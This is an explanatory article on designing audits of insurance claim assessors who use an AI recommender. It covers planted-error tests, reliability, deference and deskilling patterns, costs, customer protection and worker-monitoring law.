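Examiners use this formula for multiple-choice questions, where c is the chance of guessing correctly. When this floor is high, an item is nearly useless. For people with an even chance of doing the human part, a test needs (1 + c)/(1 − c) times as many items as one without a floor. An assessor who accepts every recommendation is right on 95% of ordinary claims, so c is 0.95. It therefore takes 39 ordinary claims to learn as much about an assessor as from one claim with a planted error, where accepting the recommendation always fails.

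An examiner can estimate the floor before anyone takes the test by running the shortcut repeatedly. If ten runs produce no pass, the floor could still be as high as 26%, and it takes 29 runs without a pass to show that it is below 10%. The examiner also has to try the strongest shortcut. In about 700 simulated runs, Peh and colleagues found ten items that seemed safe against a candidate who only copied the AI's answer. Only three were safe in every condition against cleverer shortcuts, such as pasting the task in pieces. The model also corrected every error in a draft when it had the source document. An assessor could therefore pass a test with planted errors by pasting the file into a second chatbot, and the insurer should try this itself before drawing conclusions about her skill.

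They would score the finished work, whoever drafted it, because the recipient has to rely on it. They would also score whether the candidate understands her own work, which she shows by answering questions about it with the AI switched off, and how she used the AI, such as whether she gave it private data. They would give no credit for speed, because a candidate who sends the AI's answer unread is always the fastest.

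On checking tasks, a candidate passes only if she catches the errors and also leaves correct statements alone, so she gains nothing by objecting to everything. Signal detection theory, which separated skill from wariness earlier, also gives the best degree of wariness. If only mistakes have a cost, the assessor should object when the evidence in the file is more likely under a wrong recommendation than under a correct one by a factor of at least

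(share correct / share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

Suppose a missed error is five times as bad as a false alarm. If the AI is right on 95% of claims, the factor is 19 × 1/5, or 3.8. In a test where half the recommendations are wrong, the factor is 1 × 1/5, or 0.2, so a sensible assessor would object on much weaker evidence than she needs in her ordinary work. This is a reason to keep errors rare in the test, as well as to count false alarms.

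### Showing that the test is valid and reliable

A test is valid for a particular use if there is evidence for each step from the candidate's answers to the decision that follows. Peh and colleagues list four steps: the score must reflect the person rather than the AI, it must hold for other tasks of the same kind, it must predict performance in the real job, and the pass mark must support fair decisions. So far they have evidence mainly for the first, and all of it comes from simulations with one model, in which one of 155 simulated copiers reached the passing standard. No published trial has yet included real candidates. Peh and colleagues work for an institute that is developing the test commercially.

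The third step matters most for an insurer because it checks whether assessors who catch more planted errors also leave fewer natural errors in the claims they approve. If they don't, the planted-error test isn't measuring their ability to catch natural errors.

Reliability is how far differences in scores reflect lasting differences between people rather than the luck of which cases each one got. In a simplified form,

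reliability = V / (V + E/n)

where V is the variance of people's true scores, E is the variance from case to case and n is the number of cases. Suppose assessors correct 60% of errors on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then V is 0.01 and E is 0.23, and a reliability of 0.8 takes 92 planted errors each. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, 39 are enough. The more alike the assessors are, the harder it is to rank them.

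### One audit for the claims department

Suppose a department has 20 assessors who each handle 10,000 claims a year, and the AI is wrong on about 5%. A year's audit could work like this:

1. Before the AI arrives, or as soon as possible afterwards, each assessor decides 50 settled claims from the original files. This is the baseline for her unaided skill.

2. Every month, two experts decide 50 of the department's recent claims without seeing the AI's output or the assessor's decision. Over a year, these 600 claims measure the AI's error rate to within about 1.7 percentage points. They also contain about 30 of its natural errors, which the insurer can use to make realistic test claims.

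3. The insurer collects 200 claims with known answers and a plausible wrong recommendation for each. For every assessor, a coin toss decides whether each claim enters her queue with the wrong recommendation or with all of the AI's output hidden. She therefore gets about 100 of each kind over the year, along with 200 test claims on which the recommendation is correct.

4. The software also hides the AI's output on 2% of her real claims, so that a missing recommendation doesn't reveal a test. If her decision on one of these differs from the AI's, a second assessor settles it.

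5. In a training session, she decides 100 simulated claims on which two options are acceptable and a coin decides which one the AI recommends. This gives her flip rate. The insurer never randomises recommendations on real claims.

6. A year after the baseline, she takes another unaided test on 50 new claims of equal difficulty. Assessors without the AI take it too, or the insurer withdraws the AI from a random half of the department.

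The comparison in the third step can show whether the selective assessor, who corrects 60% of the AI's errors, is deferring to it. If she is right on 90% of the same kind of claims with the output hidden, seeing the AI's answer lowers her accuracy by about 30 percentage points, give or take 11. If she is right on only 60%, she isn't deferring, and those claims are hard for her.

Fifty unaided claims are too few to detect a small decline in one assessor, but the department's 1,000 claims would usually be enough to detect a fall of just over four points if assessors change by similar amounts.

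### What each explanation predicts

With invented but plausible figures, four kinds of assessor would produce these results:

| Result | Independent and skilled | Deferential | Deskilled | Indiscriminately sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on claims the AI gets wrong, output hidden | 85% | 85% | 60% | 85% |
| Corrects wrong recommendations | 80% | 35% | 50% | 80% |
| Changes correct recommendations | 2% | 1% | Varies | 30% |
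| Flip rate | 10 points | 70 points | Varies | Zero or below |
| Unaided accuracy since the baseline | Steady at 90% | Steady at 90% | Down from 90% to 70% | Steady at 90% |

Two of the deskilled assessor's results depend on whether she knows that her judgement has got worse. If she knows, she may rely on the AI and change very little, but if she doesn't, she will overrule correct recommendations. An assessor who is both deskilled and deferential does badly with the output hidden and worse with it shown. A newcomer with low unaided scores and no higher earlier scores may never have acquired the skill.

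The insurer should decide how to respond to each pattern before it has any results. It can leave the independent and skilled assessor alone and test her less the following year. More training in insurance would not address the deferential assessor's problem. The insurer could instead show her the evidence before the verdict, make changing a recommendation as easy as approving it, and then repeat the third step to see whether the gap has closed. If most of the department is deferential, the insurer should suspect the screen or the workload before it blames the staff.

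The deskilled assessor needs regular practice without the AI, and a second reviewer on her larger claims until her scores recover. The sceptical assessor should see the correct recommendations she changed, along with the AI's measured accuracy. With this AI, she would correct 40 errors in every 1,000 claims but replace 285 correct recommendations with wrong ones.

### Cost, and harm to customers

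Each assessor handles about 550 test claims a year. At 12 minutes per claim, this takes the department 2,200 hours. The experts need another 400 hours for the monthly sample and about 370 to check the answers to the test claims, if two experts each spend 20 minutes per claim. The total is about 3,000 hours, or a little over 7% of the department's working time.

The AI makes 10,000 errors a year on the department's 200,000 claims. If the audit led to changes that raised the correction rate by ten percentage points, assessors would correct another 1,000 errors a year, with about three hours of work for each. That work is worthwhile if a missed error means someone is wrongly refused a new roof, but not if it means they are refused payment for spoiled food. There is also no evidence yet that this kind of audit would raise the rate that much. For small claims, an insurer could reasonably run only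 the monthly sample.

The tests should not harm customers, so the wrong recommendations should appear only on copies of settled claims, with invented names and no connection to the payment system. The copies still contain details of people's homes and sometimes their health, so the insurer needs a lawful basis for reusing them and should remove any details the test doesn't need.

Hiding the AI's output on real claims need not leave these customers worse off, because a second assessor settles the disagreements. An assessor who is right on 90% of claims without the AI would make about 20 mistakes on 200 claims, compared with about eight for the selective assessor with the AI. If the second assessor is also right on 90% and all their errors are independent, only about four wrong decisions remain. Hard claims would make the real figure higher, as they do for any pair of reviewers.

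### Testing staff without spying on them

An assessor can't easily refuse a request from her employer, so her consent is a weak safeguard. The insurer would do better to agree the audit with staff representatives, tell everyone that tests take place, and explain what the software records and who can see it. Assessors should be able to see their own results and challenge the answer key, since some of their challenges will be right.

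The results are a poor basis for punishing individuals. Suppose the insurer disciplined anyone who corrected fewer than 50 of 100 planted errors. Even if all 20 assessors had a true correction rate of 60%, the chance that at least one would score below 50 by bad luck is more than one in four. Staff who feared the test would also have a reason to object to too many recommendations.

Laws on monitoring workers may also apply to the audit. California's privacy rules require a risk assessment for some automated processing based on systematic observation of employees. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), a new state law will also limit employers' use of automated systems in discipline and dismissal from July 2027, and let an employee ask for a description of the data behind such a decision. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) advises employers to have a trained person review and corroborate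 what these systems recommend. An insurer that used software to score its assessors would then need a competent person to review the scores.

### If the decisions are good, why test the person?

A manager could object to most of this audit. Customers need the right decision, whether it comes from the assessor or the AI, and surveyors aren't thought incompetent because they need instruments to measure a field. Independent judgement can also produce more wrong decisions. The assessor who judged every claim from the file was right on 90% when the AI was right on 95%, so she made twice as many errors. That is a lot of extra errors to accept as insurance against the AI failing. If a broken AI would be right on 80% of claims, she is more accurate overall only if it is broken more than a third of the time. It would be cheaper to measure the accuracy of the final decisions and keep whichever arrangement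 scores highest, regardless of whose judgement it relies on.

Peh and colleagues accept much of this. They mark the finished work regardless of who drafted it, partly because marking down AI-drafted work would reward rewriting rather than judgement. They still test understanding with the AI switched off, because they think a person can't correct or defend work she can't explain.

For the manager's argument to hold, the insurer must measure the accuracy of final decisions against a key that the AI hasn't influenced. It must count the cost of errors as well as their number, since a few wrong refusals of large claims can matter more than many small overpayments. It must also notice quickly when the AI gets worse. The monthly sample of 50 claims can reveal a sudden failure. If the alarm is set at seven or more AI errors, it will go off by chance in about 1% of months while the AI is right on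 95% of claims, and in about 90% of months if accuracy has fallen to 80%. The sample would probably miss a new kind of fraud that affected one claim in 200.

Finally, the assessor's independent judgement must not be needed for any other purpose. This condition often fails, because somebody has to write the answer key and the law may require a person to consider the claim however accurate the AI is.

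If all the conditions hold, the combined accuracy of the assessor and the AI still has to be compared with the accuracy of the AI alone. If the two are the same, the assessor adds cost without improving accuracy, and the honest course is to automate those decisions openly. UK law allows this for many decisions if the insurer tells customers and lets them put their case, contest the outcome and ask for a person to intervene. Most assessors would no longer need testing, but whoever handles a contested refusal would still have to be able to judge the claim without relying on the AI.
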